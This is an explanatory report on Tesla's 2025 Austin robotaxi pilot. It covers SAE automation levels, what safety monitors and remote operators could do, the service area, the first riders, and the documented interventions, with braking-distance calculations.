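# Tesla's 2025 Austin robotaxi pilot: how it worked and how much humans backed it up

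## What Tesla launched in Austin and the terms needed to describe it

Tesla's Austin robotaxi pilot was a small ride-hailing service in which cars carried paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla opened it in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, using its Model Y SUV. Condon (2025) reported that day, in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, that Tesla was starting with 10 or 12 cars inside a limited zone. A ride cost a flat $4.20. Tesla put a person in the front passenger seat in case of trouble and also monitored the cars remotely.

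Tesla deliberately started small. Riders needed an invitation, and the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Tesla published no figures for the first day, but program leader Ashok Elluswamy posted a photograph from the command center, and Fortune read the totals off a screen in it: 112 rides and 499 miles, or about four and a half miles a ride. A month later, Tesla (2025) told its shareholders that the service was "limited in initial scope". It has since grown. In *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, Kirkham and Sriram reported in July 2026 that Tesla counted 2.5 million paid miles, 380,000 of them without a safety monitor in the car, so a monitor was aboard for about 85 percent of the distance.

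Two days before the launch, Claims Journal noted that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised investors cars "with no one in them". The cars that launched had an empty driver's seat and an employee beside it, an arrangement that everyday terms don't describe clearly. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016, gives engineers more exact terms. J3016 advises against "self-driving" because people use the word in at least three senses: for a car with no driver present, for a car in which no human is doing the driving, and for a car that automates any part of the driving. It also avoids "autonomous", partly because the word obscures whether a car depends on communication with people or systems outside it, which is an important question for a fleet supported by remote staff.

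### The driving task, fallback and the levels

J3016 starts from the driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task"), which is everything a driver does from moment to moment to move a car through traffic. It includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning lane changes and signaling, but not choosing where to go or when to leave. A passenger who types an address into an app is therefore not driving, but someone who watches for pedestrians and is ready to brake is doing part of the driving task, even with folded hands. Much of the disagreement about the Austin cars is about this point. An automated driving system, or ADS, is hardware and software that can do the whole driving task within set limits, without a human watching.

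Fallback is the response when the system can no longer drive, either because something has failed or because the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. A human may take over, or the system may bring the car to a safe stop itself. SAE International gives the example of a car in a city center that has a failure, turns on its hazard flashers, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, and a system can have one without the other. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, said in an interview with SAE International (2021) that a system may be able to pull over when there is a shoulder but not on a bridge without one.

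Operating limits are the places, roads, hours and weather in which a system may drive. The standard's term is "operational design domain", and one of its examples is a vehicle that may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. In Austin the most visible limit was the service area, or geofence, the mapped zone that rides could not leave. Companies sometimes set such limits for business as well as technical reasons, so a small zone alone does not prove that a system is weak.

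The standard has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a person could drive). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must supervise throughout and respond to road events that the system cannot recognize or handle. At Level 3, the system drives, and a human need not watch the road but must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system does the whole driving task and its own fallback within its operating limits, and anyone in the car is a passenger.

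Wendling insisted that there are no further gradations. A system that needs somebody to keep paying attention because it sometimes goes wrong is not an ADS, even if the manufacturer says it does the whole driving task.

An automation level expresses what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests can establish it conclusively. A system that its makers intend for Level 4 therefore remains Level 4 on a test vehicle, even while a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. So Tesla could put someone in its Austin cars to pay attention and still have a Level 4 design under the standard. This also means that an outsider can learn little from a level about how often a car needs a person. Finding that out requires looking at what the people around the car could do and what they did.

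### Four human roles

The people who back up an automated car differ in how well they see the road, what they can do to the car and how quickly they can do it.

A safety driver is a trained employee in the driver's seat. If a van backs out of a driveway and the system does not slow down, the safety driver sees the van through the windshield and can brake or steer around it as fast as any alert motorist. According to Reuters' *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025), Tesla notified users in July 2025 that rides in California had a safety driver, while rides elsewhere were "conducted autonomously".

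The employee in the Austin cars was a safety monitor, who sat in the front passenger seat with much the same view of the road as a driver but no steering wheel or pedals in reach. Riders had "Pull Over" and "Support" buttons on the rear screen, and the monitor had an additional "Stop in Lane" control on the main screen, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's New Camera Cleaning Feature and the Future of Cleaning Robotaxis*. A monitor can notice a hazard as early as a safety driver would, but must then reach for a control, and a command to stop in lane cannot steer the car out of the way. Fortune (2025) reported that in the first weeks, a monitor had to stop a car from running a railroad crossing as a train approached. Stopping was the right remedy there, but it would have been a poor one for a car already on the tracks. It was unclear at the time what else the monitors could do. Smart Cities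 Dive asked Tesla about their ability to prevent an accident and got no reply.

J3016 has no entry for a person in this position. Its closest example is someone in the back seat who holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, and lets go if a dog walks into its path. SAE International classes that person as a driver because watching and responding are part of the driving task. Whether Tesla's monitors also count as drivers depends on whether the design relied on their watching or they were there only to supervise a test, which an onlooker could not tell.

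The remaining two roles belong to remote operators, Tesla employees at desks who help a car over a network. In remote assistance, the operator sends advice or a discrete command while the car's own system keeps driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote operator looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The operator sees the road late, and only because the car sent a request, so the car's system must still brake if a cyclist appears in the meantime. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, likewise defined remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle.

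Some companies limit their remote staff to advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the US senator Edward Markey that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can give information and advice but cannot drive. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told Markey in its own letter that advice arrives, on average, within seconds of a car's request. That is fast enough to help a car waiting behind a bag but far too slow for avoiding collisions, which Waymo leaves to the car.

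In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates the car directly, though the person, desk and cameras may be the same as in remote assistance. Wendling explained the difference with the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car signals the operations center. It is remote assistance if the person there sends instructions and the car makes the pass on its own, and remote driving if the person works the steering and brakes with a joystick while watching the camera feed. In Wendling's account, a car that relies on a remote driver in this way is Level 3, and one that needs only instructions is Level 4.

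Latency, the delay between the car and the remote operator, adds to a remote driver's reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' remote staff, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 feet in that time. Markey's staff found no comparable threshold for remote assistance. The connection may also drop. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in an article carried by Claims Journal that remote driving could work for a test of ten cars, but that in a fleet of a million, a lost connection at the worst moment would happen every day.

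A remote operator who watches live video without touching the controls is harder to classify. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts this as remote driving if the person is monitoring the road in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions. So it matters whether Tesla's staff watched the cars continuously or waited for a request.

Tesla's remote operators may both advise the car and drive it. In a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026, Tesla described advice and discrete commands as the usual help, and direct driving at low speed as a last resort. Its crash reports call the same staff "teleoperators", a term SAE International avoids because writers use "teleoperation" inconsistently. The word alone does not show whether the operator advised the car or drove it. Either would be an intervention, meaning any act by a monitor or remote operator that changes what the car was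 doing.

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and the Austin software

Tesla also sells car owners a product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised). The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the owner has to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be ready to take control at any moment. Condon called the name a misnomer for that reason. The product is Level 2 in SAE International's terms, and Tesla does not dispute this. Tesla calls the car an "L2 vehicle" in its *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service*.

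Before the Austin launch, Musk promised an "unsupervised" version of the software, which Condon reported he described as an improved version of Full Self-Driving. On Tesla's July 2025 earnings call, Musk said the release available to customers was several months behind what people experienced in the Austin robotaxis, because Tesla had focused on driving there with no one in the driver's seat (MarketBeat, 2025). This suggests that the robotaxis ran a newer branch of the same software rather than a separate system.

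The other difference is the job Tesla assigned to the system. In its letter to Markey, Tesla calls the robotaxi software an automated driving system and states that its design allows it to perform the driving task without remote assistance. SAE International reserves that term for Levels 3 to 5, so Tesla was classifying the Austin software at a higher level of automation than the product it sells to owners.

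All of this comes from Tesla or Musk, and it concerns what the company intended and how recent the software was. Neither compared how far the two versions could drive between mistakes. "Unsupervised" also describes the empty driver's seat better than the service as a whole, since a supervisor sat in the passenger seat.

### The layers of protection

Tesla did not leave safety to the software alone. The pilot had six layers of protection, listed here in roughly the order in which they come into play:

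1. Operating limits. Tesla decides in advance where and when the cars may drive. Musk said in May 2025 that they would keep to the parts of Austin that were safe for them and avoid difficult intersections.
2. The choice of riders. Tesla invites the passengers, and under Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* they may not sit in the front-left seat, where they could reach the wheel.
3. The car's own system. It does the driving task and, if it works as an ADS at Level 4 should, its own fallback.
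4. The safety monitor. An employee watches the road from the passenger seat and can stop the car.
5. The remote operators. They respond when the car's system or a rider asks for help, usually with advice or a command and in rare cases by driving the car slowly themselves.
6. Field staff. If nobody can get the car moving from a distance, a Tesla representative goes out and recovers it by hand.

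## The cars, the service area and the riders

Before the pilot began, Tesla chose the vehicle, streets, operating hours and eligible riders. These choices affected how hard the driving would be, and so how often the software was likely to need human help.

### The car

The robotaxi was a 2025 Model Y, an electric SUV that Tesla also sells to the public, with a gold "Robotaxi" mark on the front door, according to Dezeen's *Tesla launches robotaxi service in Austin with Model Y cars*. It relies on cameras to detect its surroundings, a design Tesla called a "camera-only architecture" in its July shareholder update (*Form 8-K*, 2025). The robotaxis of Waymo and Amazon's Zoox also use radar and lidar, a laser-based sensor (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

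Lidar measures the distance to an object directly, while a camera-only car has to estimate it from images. Tesla's cars do this with neural networks that the company trains on data from its customers' cars. Tesla told shareholders that this approach lets it keep improving safety and add cars quickly. But when glare, rain or dirt obscures the cameras' view, the car has no other kind of sensor to make up for it.

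Before the launch, Musk said the cars were "unmodified Tesla cars coming straight from the factory", according to Molla in *Musk says every Tesla is "capable of being a robotaxi"*. He concluded that every new Tesla was capable of driving unsupervised. The only difference he described from other Teslas was newer software, which he expected to merge with the main branch soon, Electrek reported.

Within days of the launch, Business Insider reported that Tesla was modifying Model Ys for the service. According to Molla's summary, the changes included tougher, self-cleaning cameras and a second telecommunications unit, which connected the car to remote operators and supplied its GPS position. Onlookers in Austin had already spotted an unusually large housing on the rear window. Singh, in *Tesla’s ‘Project Halo’ Revealed*, linked the housing to the second unit and noted that customers' cars have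 only one. Elluswamy's photograph of the command center appeared to show video arriving from six cameras on each car, which Singh thought might be too much for a single modem.

Singh reconciled the two accounts by taking Musk to mean the cameras and the driving computer, which are standard on every car. On this view, the second unit is equipment for running a taxi service and does not make the car drive any better. That is reasonable, but if the Austin cars were safe partly because staff could reach them over a reliable connection, their record is weaker evidence of what a customer's car could do without one. To support his conclusion about every new Tesla, Musk needed evidence that the remote link was unnecessary, and the launch did not provide it.

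The robotaxis' hardware later diverged further from that of customers' cars. Singh had thought the reported camera cleaning was a software feature that owners would eventually get too. But by January 2026, newly built robotaxis had camera washers that customers' cars lacked, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Model Y Has Secret Features Yours Doesn’t* (2026), which relied on observations by Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor who runs a popular account about the company.

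### How many cars

Tesla has never given an exact fleet count for Austin (Briefly, *Tesla expands Robotaxi geofence, but not the garage*). Most of the published numbers come from Musk, who gave them as plans. In April 2025 he spoke of 10 to 20 cars (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says first Tesla robotaxis in Austin will be a fleet*). In May he told CNBC that Tesla would start with "probably 10 for a week" and then go to 20, 30 and 40 (in Slashdot's press roundup, *Tesla Begins Driverless Robotaxi Service in Austin, Texas*).

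Launch coverage stayed within that range. Bloomberg News' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* gave 10 to 20, and GDN Online gave "some 20". The technology site TechCrunch, again citing Musk, put the fleet at about 10. Its report, reprinted as BusinessGhana's *Tesla launches robotaxi rides in Austin with big promises and unanswered questions*, also drew on Ed Niedermeyer, the author of a book about Tesla, who had found what looked like the robotaxi depot in a parking lot near Oltorf Street. TechCrunch judged his account to be in line with Musk's number. But it did not publish a separate count, and other Model Ys were parked in the same lot, so his account shows that Musk's figure is plausible more than it independently confirms it.

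The planned growth to 20, 30 and 40 cars came slowly. A month after the launch, Fortune still put the fleet at around a dozen vehicles. Tesla said in late August that it had enlarged the fleet by 50 percent (Tesla North, *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service Area in Austin Ahead of Public Launch*, 2025), but it did not give the starting number. The new total would have been 18 if Tesla started with a dozen cars, or 30 if it started with 20. Musk had expected about a thousand within a few months. Almost a year after the launch, Austin officials put the number at roughly 50, compared with about 300 for Waymo, according to Quartz (2026).

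If 10 to 20 cars shared the 112 rides and 499 miles on the command-center screen for the first day, each averaged about 6 to 11 rides and 25 to 50 miles with passengers. Either way, the fleet was small enough that Tesla could afford to put an employee in every car and, if it wanted, another at a desk for each one, which would be far harder with a thousand cars.

### The operating limits

Tesla kept the cars to what Musk considered the safest parts of Austin, which spared both the software and the people backing it up some difficult situations. Such limits can only exclude what a company can predict, which in practice means places, times and, less reliably, weather, so the cars still have to deal with what other people do on the road.

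The first zone covered about 20 square miles (Juurikas, 2025, *Tesla robotaxi roundup*). ArenaEV reported that it was in south-central Austin, from Zilker and South Lamar to Lakeshore and East Riverside-Oltorf. In a zone this size, a company can drive the same streets repeatedly, find where its software makes mistakes, and either fix the software or avoid those places. It is unclear how thoroughly Tesla had done this. Electrek compared Tesla unfavorably with Waymo, which tested in Austin for six months with a safety driver and six months without one before opening its service there. The day before Tesla's launch, Niedermeyer still saw Model Ys entering and leaving the company's depot with an employee behind the wheel.

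Limiting the service area did not control the traffic inside it. On launch morning, Niedermeyer saw a robotaxi brake suddenly twice before it had picked up a rider, once in the middle of an intersection. Both times, it was passing police vehicles parked in lots beside the road. TechCrunch could not establish why the car braked, but choosing different neighborhoods would not have kept it away from parked police vehicles.

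The service area also included some fixed hazards. The close call at a railroad crossing happened on the same day in July that Musk first enlarged the zone, according to Fortune (2025). Crossings are mapped, so Tesla could have planned routes around them, but its limits evidently left at least one for the software to handle. When the software failed to handle it, the monitor was the next layer of protection.

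The service closed from midnight to 6 a.m., which avoided the hours around 2 a.m., when Texas bars close and drunk drivers and pedestrians are more common. It still ran during both rush hours and for several hours after dark, since the sun sets in Austin at about 8:30 p.m. in late June. The schedule may have had as much to do with staffing as with driving. Carscoops had no doubt that the need for an employee in every car was part of the reason.

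Bloomberg News reported that the terms early riders posted excluded the airport. This meant the software did not have to handle the terminals' combination of heavy traffic, cars stopping in two or three rows, people stepping out with luggage and officers directing drivers by hand. But every ride began and ended at the side of a street, where similar problems occur on a smaller scale. Singh described a ride in the first days on which a robotaxi was turning into a space at its destination when a UPS truck began to reverse toward it, and the monitor stopped the car.

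Weather was the least definite of the limits. Tesla told riders that service "may be limited or unavailable" in inclement weather, and its terms of service, which Slashdot quoted, allowed it to change or cancel a ride for weather. Neither the notice nor the quoted terms set a threshold for rain or visibility, so an outsider cannot tell whether a light shower was enough to stop the cars. Heavy rain blurs lenses, hides lane markings and lengthens braking distances, so suspending service avoids conditions that are especially hard for a car with only cameras. Reuters' *Tesla on track to launch robotaxi trial in Austin, Texas* reported that a US regulator was already questioning Tesla in May about driving in poor visibility. The limits still allowed driving in low sun on a clear evening. A storm could also break during a ride, and the car would then be outside its operating limits with a passenger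 aboard and would need its fallback.

A car can avoid a difficult intersection by taking a longer route, and the passenger may never notice. Tesla did not publish a list of the intersections it meant to avoid, and its cars could still have trouble at the ones it kept. On the first day, a car carrying Rob Maurer, a former host of the podcast Tesla Daily, began a left turn, abandoned it and swerved back toward its original path. It was briefly in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Fortune (2025) quoted Maurer as saying from the back seat that no other vehicles were in sight, although the driver behind honked.

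Highways have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians, which makes them simpler in some ways than city streets. But at highway speed there is less time to react to a mistake, and a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. This is a serious drawback for a service whose monitors relied on commands to stop or pull over. When Tesla later added freeway routes, it moved the monitor into the driver's seat for them, according to Briefly, to serve as a safety driver. In its July filing, Tesla reported that a new Model Y had driven itself from the factory to its buyer's home, a trip of about 30 minutes that included highways. The trip shows that the software could drive on highways, but one trip is too few to show how often it would fail.

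Tesla enlarged the service area in July, early August, late August and late October 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026). The area covered around 80 square miles from 3 August, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla doubles Austin Robotaxi service area to 80 square miles*. Tesla told Tesla North that it covered 173 square miles from 26 August. By the end of October it covered 243 square miles, about twelve times its original size.

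Each expansion of the service area added streets that Tesla had at first left out, so a car's November record covers different, and probably harder, driving than its June record. Even if the cars needed the same amount of human help in both months, the software may have improved.

### A ride from booking to drop-off

Riders in June 2025 needed an invitation, which Tesla sent out in the week before the launch. According to Electrek, invitees had to accept the terms of service, the rider rules, a privacy notice and a policy on service animals. ArenaEV listed further conditions, including a payment card on file and a limit of one guest, who had to be an adult. The website Not a Tesla App reported that invitees used a special link to download the app, which worked only on iPhones. Signing in with a Tesla account imported their profile and payment details.

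The rider typed in a destination inside the zone. According to Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*, the app then shows the fare and estimated wait. The Driven's *Tesla launches driverless Robotaxi service* (2025) reports that Joe Tegtmeyer, a drone pilot and Tesla enthusiast, requested a ride to a local botanical garden and got a car seven minutes away. At the flat fare of $4.20, the first day's 112 rides would have brought in about $470, much less than it must have cost to staff the cars.

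The app set the pickup point, and the rider could not change it. Some people had to walk up to a block. Herbert Ong, who runs a Tesla fan account, and his companion Xander Sky had to walk about a quarter of a mile because the car would not pick them up on the main road nearby. Fortune reported that Sky compared it on their livestream to "Pokemon hunting". The fixed pickup points were in effect another operating limit, because Tesla could send customers to a place that suited the car instead of having to find somewhere to stop near them, as a human taxi driver does.

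The car's exterior lights pulsed when it arrived, which helped riders pick it out from the many other Teslas in Austin, according to Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features*. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* reported that the rider compared the license plate with the one in the app, and the monitor checked the rider's identity. Riders sat in the back, fastened their seatbelts and tapped "Start" to set off.

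Tesla has since relaxed the rules on who may ride, allowing up to three passengers and teenagers with parental consent, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Updates Robotaxi Terms*. The current rules set a minimum age of 13 for someone riding with an adult and cap the total load at 800 pounds. They also forbid passengers to try to take control with the steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who sees danger coming can only ask the car to stop or call for help.

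Riders could contact support or ask the car to pull over from the screen or the app. According to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, a help page published after the launch, "Support" connects the rider to a member of staff. "Pull Over" tells the car to stop at the nearest safe location, and a representative then contacts the rider. When one streamer tried "Pull Over" on launch day, the car stopped briefly in the middle of a road and then drove on, Bloomberg News reported. Tesla designed the car to stop in its lane if it detects a collision, switch on its hazard lights and open a voice connection to support staff, who call 911 if nobody in the car answers.

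At the destination, the rider got out and closed the doors. Tesla warns in its rules that an open door may affect the car's ability to move. It told early riders that it would use the cabin camera after each trip to check that the car was ready for the next one, and its later help page lists cleaning fees of $50 for food spills and $150 for more serious messes. The app also showed an option to leave a tip, but tapping it brought up a cartoon hedgehog and the words "Just kidding", according to Singh.

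In terms of service quoted by Slashdot, Tesla warned that riders "may not always be delivered to their intended destinations" and limited its total liability to the fare or $100, whichever was greater, to the extent that the law allowed. Tesla also told riders not to rely on the service in an emergency, for example to get to a hospital.

### The first riders and their videos

Tesla hand-picked its first passengers, whom Bloomberg News described as "a friendly group of retail investors and social media influencers". Fortune reported that most of the prominent ones had traveled to Austin for the occasion. Merritt was among them and, according to Fortune, so was Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush who was recommending Tesla shares with a price target of $500. Ives told clients that the rides had exceeded his firm's expectations. Bloomberg reported that a member of his team had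 taken one.

Choosing such riders made the service easier to run. Enthusiasts know how a Tesla's doors and screens work, and they are good-humored about problems such as a two-hour delay to the start or having to chase the car down the street. They were less likely than ordinary customers to panic, complain or leave a door open. The age limit kept out children, and the small number of invitations kept demand low enough for about a dozen cars to meet.

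Tesla encouraged the early riders to film, and TechCrunch observed that nearly all the information about the launch was coming from the company's biggest supporters. Other information was hard to get. Tesla had tried to block two requests for records, one from TechCrunch to the Texas Department of Transportation and one from Reuters to the city of Austin. It argued that the records TechCrunch requested contained trade secrets. Tesla's rider rules also prohibit any equipment intended to measure or collect information about the car's features, so an invited engineer could not, for example, have brought instruments to log how hard the car braked.

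Most of the launch videos were uneventful, with cars driving short distances, stopping for pedestrians and parking. The people filming admired the company, and some owned its shares, so they may have left out bad moments. Tesla could also withdraw access from anyone who posted footage of a rule violation or of "misuse of the Robotaxi", though as worded this covers bad behavior by riders and does not forbid showing a driving mistake. Some riders did show mistakes, including Maurer, who published the swerve into the wrong lane. His video is better evidence than the same footage from a critic would be, because he had every reason to leave it out.

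The larger problem with the smooth rides is that there were too few of them. When no failures occur in *n* independent trials, a standard statistical rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Even if all 112 rides on the first day had gone perfectly, that limit would be 2.7 percent, or one failure in every 37 rides. Measured by distance, a perfect 499 miles would be compatible with one failure every 166 miles. A full-time cabdriver who made a dangerous mistake that often would make one every few days. The rides were also short, so each gave the software few chances to go wrong. Two of the livestreamed trips lasted only five and three minutes.

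Alarming clips can make mistakes seem more common than they were, because dramatic clips spread much further than ordinary ones. New Mobility News' *Tesla’s robotaxi service debut in Austin sparks safety concerns* (2025) described videos of cars apparently ignoring red lights, speeding and driving in the wrong direction. The videos led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for vehicle safety, to ask Tesla for information. One authentic clip can establish that a mistake happened, but working out how common such mistakes were requires a count of all the rides, including those that nobody filmed or posted. Where a monitor stepped in, as with the UPS truck, the footage also can't show whether the car would have stopped by itself.

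Even a complete, unedited video from the back seat would not show remote help. At least one rider on launch day said Tesla's remote support team had to assist in some way, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. The same rider later described the trip as very smooth.

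## The safety monitor in the passenger seat

How much protection the safety monitors gave depended on what their controls did, which Tesla has said very little about. Senator Markey asked Tesla only about its remote staff. In its reply, which his office published with those of other companies, Tesla listed the commands available to its remote operators but did not mention the person in the car. Most of what outsiders know about the monitors comes from videos that riders filmed from the back seat.

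### The controls

The monitor's best-established controls are two touchscreen commands, "Pull Over" and "Stop in Lane". Engadget reported at the launch that ordinary Teslas do not have them, and one video shows a monitor tapping "Stop in Lane" and the car stopping. The video establishes what that button does, but not how hard it makes the car brake.

"Pull Over" requires the car's own system to find a safe place and drive there, so it is of limited use to a monitor who has just seen that system make a mistake. "Stop in Lane" only requires the car to brake where it is.

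Viewers of the first livestreams suspected that the monitors had a third control. Many monitors rode with their right hand on a handle beside the seat, and Engadget noted that the handle might have emergency controls, though nobody had confirmed this. Aregay, in *Elon Musk Responds to The Suggestion*, reported that the monitors' fingers hovered over the button that opens the passenger door in an ordinary Model Y. Critics called the button a "kill switch" and concluded that Tesla had turned it into an emergency brake.

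Some Tesla owners pressed the button in their own cars while Full Self-Driving was on, and the cars kept driving. The button therefore does nothing during a normal drive, so Tesla could have given it another function in the robotaxis, but the test can't show that it did. Musk did not settle the question either. When a Tesla fan posted a parody video in which he pressed the button in his own Model Y and cut to footage of a large explosion, Musk replied twice with laughing emojis.

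Some later articles treated the guess as a fact. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* (2025) described monitors with their fingers on a kill switch. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* also mentioned a kill switch, but it drew on Electrek's report, so it adds little independent evidence. An emergency stop is still the most natural explanation for employees keeping a finger in the same awkward place for a whole ride. But in the best-known emergency of the first week, the monitor reached for the touchscreen instead.

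There is no sign that a monitor could steer or accelerate from the passenger seat. A monitor might have been able to lean across and grab the wheel, but that may not have worked. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* relayed a report in January 2026 that the robotaxis' software ignored a passenger who tugged on the wheel. It is unclear whether the cars had the same lockout in 2025, when monitors were aboard. To be sure of getting full control, a monitor had to wait until the car stopped, get out and move to the driver's seat.

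### Interventions that riders recorded

Riders reported several occasions on which a monitor stepped in. These cases help show what monitors did, but not how often they had to do it. Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis* could not determine how heavily the cars relied on human help.

The best-documented intervention involved a reversing UPS truck and happened within three days of the launch. The car was turning into a space at the side of the street to let out Dave Lee, a Tesla investor with a YouTube channel. According to Futurism (2025), it failed to recognize that the truck was backing into the same space. Futurism noted in a separate article that the truck's backup lights were on. Aregay reported that the robotaxi kept moving forward until the two vehicles appeared to be on a collision course. The monitor then tapped "Stop in Lane" on the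 center touchscreen, the car stopped, and Lee ended his ride there.

Accounts of the incident differ on how well the truck driver and the monitor behaved. Teslarati's *Watch the first true Tesla Robotaxi intervention by safety monitor* (2025), from a site friendly to the company, put part of the blame on the truck driver, who might have cut the robotaxi off to take a space that looked too small for the truck. In flyingpenguin's *Tesla Robotaxi Crime Stopped by Driver*, a blogger hostile to Tesla counted about five seconds between the monitor's first move toward the controls and the tap on the screen. The monitor may have spent some of that time waiting to see whether the car would stop by itself.

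The stop kept the robotaxi from driving into the truck, but the truck could still have reversed into the robotaxi. A safety driver could have backed away or sounded the horn. The monitor had no known way to make the car reverse and had to rely on the UPS driver to notice the car and stop.

On 25 June, a Tesla content creator who calls himself Dirty Tesla posted that his robotaxi had trouble getting out of a tight parking lot after dropping him off. It backed up toward a parked car, and he thought its tire touched the car. His video shows the robotaxi stopping abruptly and flashing its hazard lights. He wrote that the driver of the parked car then left, and that the monitor got out, moved to the driver's seat and drove the robotaxi away.

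The video does not show the change of seats, so his account is the only source for that part. Futurism took the hazard lights as a sign that the monitor had stopped the car. But the cars also turn on their hazard lights automatically after detecting a collision, so the monitor may have had no part in it. If his account is right, the monitor helped by driving, which was impossible from the passenger seat.

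The third case is the close call at a railroad crossing in July. The rider was Joe Tegtmeyer, the drone pilot who had taken one of the first rides. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes him as saying that the robotaxi "did not see that" and that the monitor had to stop it until the train passed. Tegtmeyer could not know what the software had detected, but he admired the service and described the 42-minute ride as almost perfect.

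In August, the investment firm ARK Invest, a Tesla shareholder and enthusiastic promoter, released a video of a ride in which the car failed to complete a left turn and got stuck in traffic. The monitor got out in the road, moved to the driver's seat and drove the rest of the way. Electrek pointed out that ARK's edits hid how long the change took and how the monitor got around the other vehicles. A stop command would not have helped, because the car had already stopped. Tesla's seating arrangement also put the monitor on foot in live traffic during the change.

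Monitors did not intervene every time a car had trouble. *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* (Dnistran, 2025) described a car that looped around a busy lot looking for the exit while the monitor did not stop it. The monitor could easily have stopped the car, but it would then have blocked the lot.

### What a stop can fix

The value of a stop command depends first on distance. Suppose that a robotaxi is traveling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 meters per second, when a hazard appears ahead and the software does not react. Assume that the monitor takes 1.5 seconds to recognize the hazard and press a control, and that the car then brakes at 7 meters per second squared, which is a hard stop on dry pavement. The total distance has two parts:

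- Reaction: 13.4 × 1.5 ≈ 20 meters
- Braking: 13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 13 meters

The car therefore needs about 33 meters, or 108 feet, to stop. If the hazard is 25 meters away, the car is 5 meters from it when the brakes come on, and hits it at about 24 miles per hour.

Both assumptions may be optimistic. Each extra second of hesitation adds 13 meters, so a monitor who needs 2.5 seconds to find a button on a screen stops the car in 46 meters instead of 33. The five seconds that the blogger counted in the UPS incident were quick enough at parking speed, but at 30 miles per hour the car would travel 67 meters in that time before it began to brake. If "Stop in Lane" brakes more gently, say at 3 meters per second squared, the braking distance alone grows to 30 meters.

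A safety driver also needs time to react, but can steer as well as brake. Moving a car 2 meters to the side at a sideways acceleration of 4 meters per second squared takes one second, not counting the time to straighten out afterward. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 13 meters in that second, roughly the distance it needs to brake to a halt. So for a hazard straight ahead on a city street, the lack of a steering wheel may make little difference. At 60 miles per hour, however, the braking distance quadruples to 51 meters while the swerve takes only 27, which makes the passenger seat a much worse place from which to supervise a car on a highway.

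How well stopping the car works depends on the kind of mistake as well as the speed. It works well when the car is about to go somewhere it shouldn't, such as through a red light, into a crosswalk with people in it or onto a railroad crossing. The monitor doesn't have to work out what the software got wrong, and the car is usually safer stationary than moving.

"Stop in Lane" is a poor remedy for a car that is already in the wrong place. Carrier Management (2025), carrying a Reuters report, said Maurer's robotaxi spent about six seconds in the oncoming lane. Teslarati, apparently describing the same episode, noted that the monitor did not intervene. That was probably the right decision, since "Stop in Lane" would have left the car standing in the oncoming lane. Unlike a safety driver, who could have steered back across the line, the monitor had to rely on the software to do so, which it did.

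A stop command also can't help when the car's mistake is to brake or stop. Reuters described a video in which a car braked for no visible reason, hard enough to throw the passenger forward and their belongings onto the floor. Futurism mentioned another car that stopped in the middle of the road, seemingly because it mistook a tree's shadow for an object. In such cases, the danger is being hit from behind, and the car needs to accelerate. The monitor had no accelerator pedal, so they had to wait for the software to drive on or for a remote operator to help.

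Even a gentle, intentional stop can be hazardous in the wrong place. Farzad Mesbahi, a former Tesla program manager, and his companion asked to be dropped off early, and their car stopped at an intersection with a traffic light. They got out and hurried to the sidewalk. Kara Kockelman, a transportation engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Reuters that dropping people off at the edge of a busy intersection or in the middle of a six-lane road was "pretty dangerous". A monitor who stopped a car in such a place would have had to keep the passengers inside until the car could move again.

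### Watching without driving

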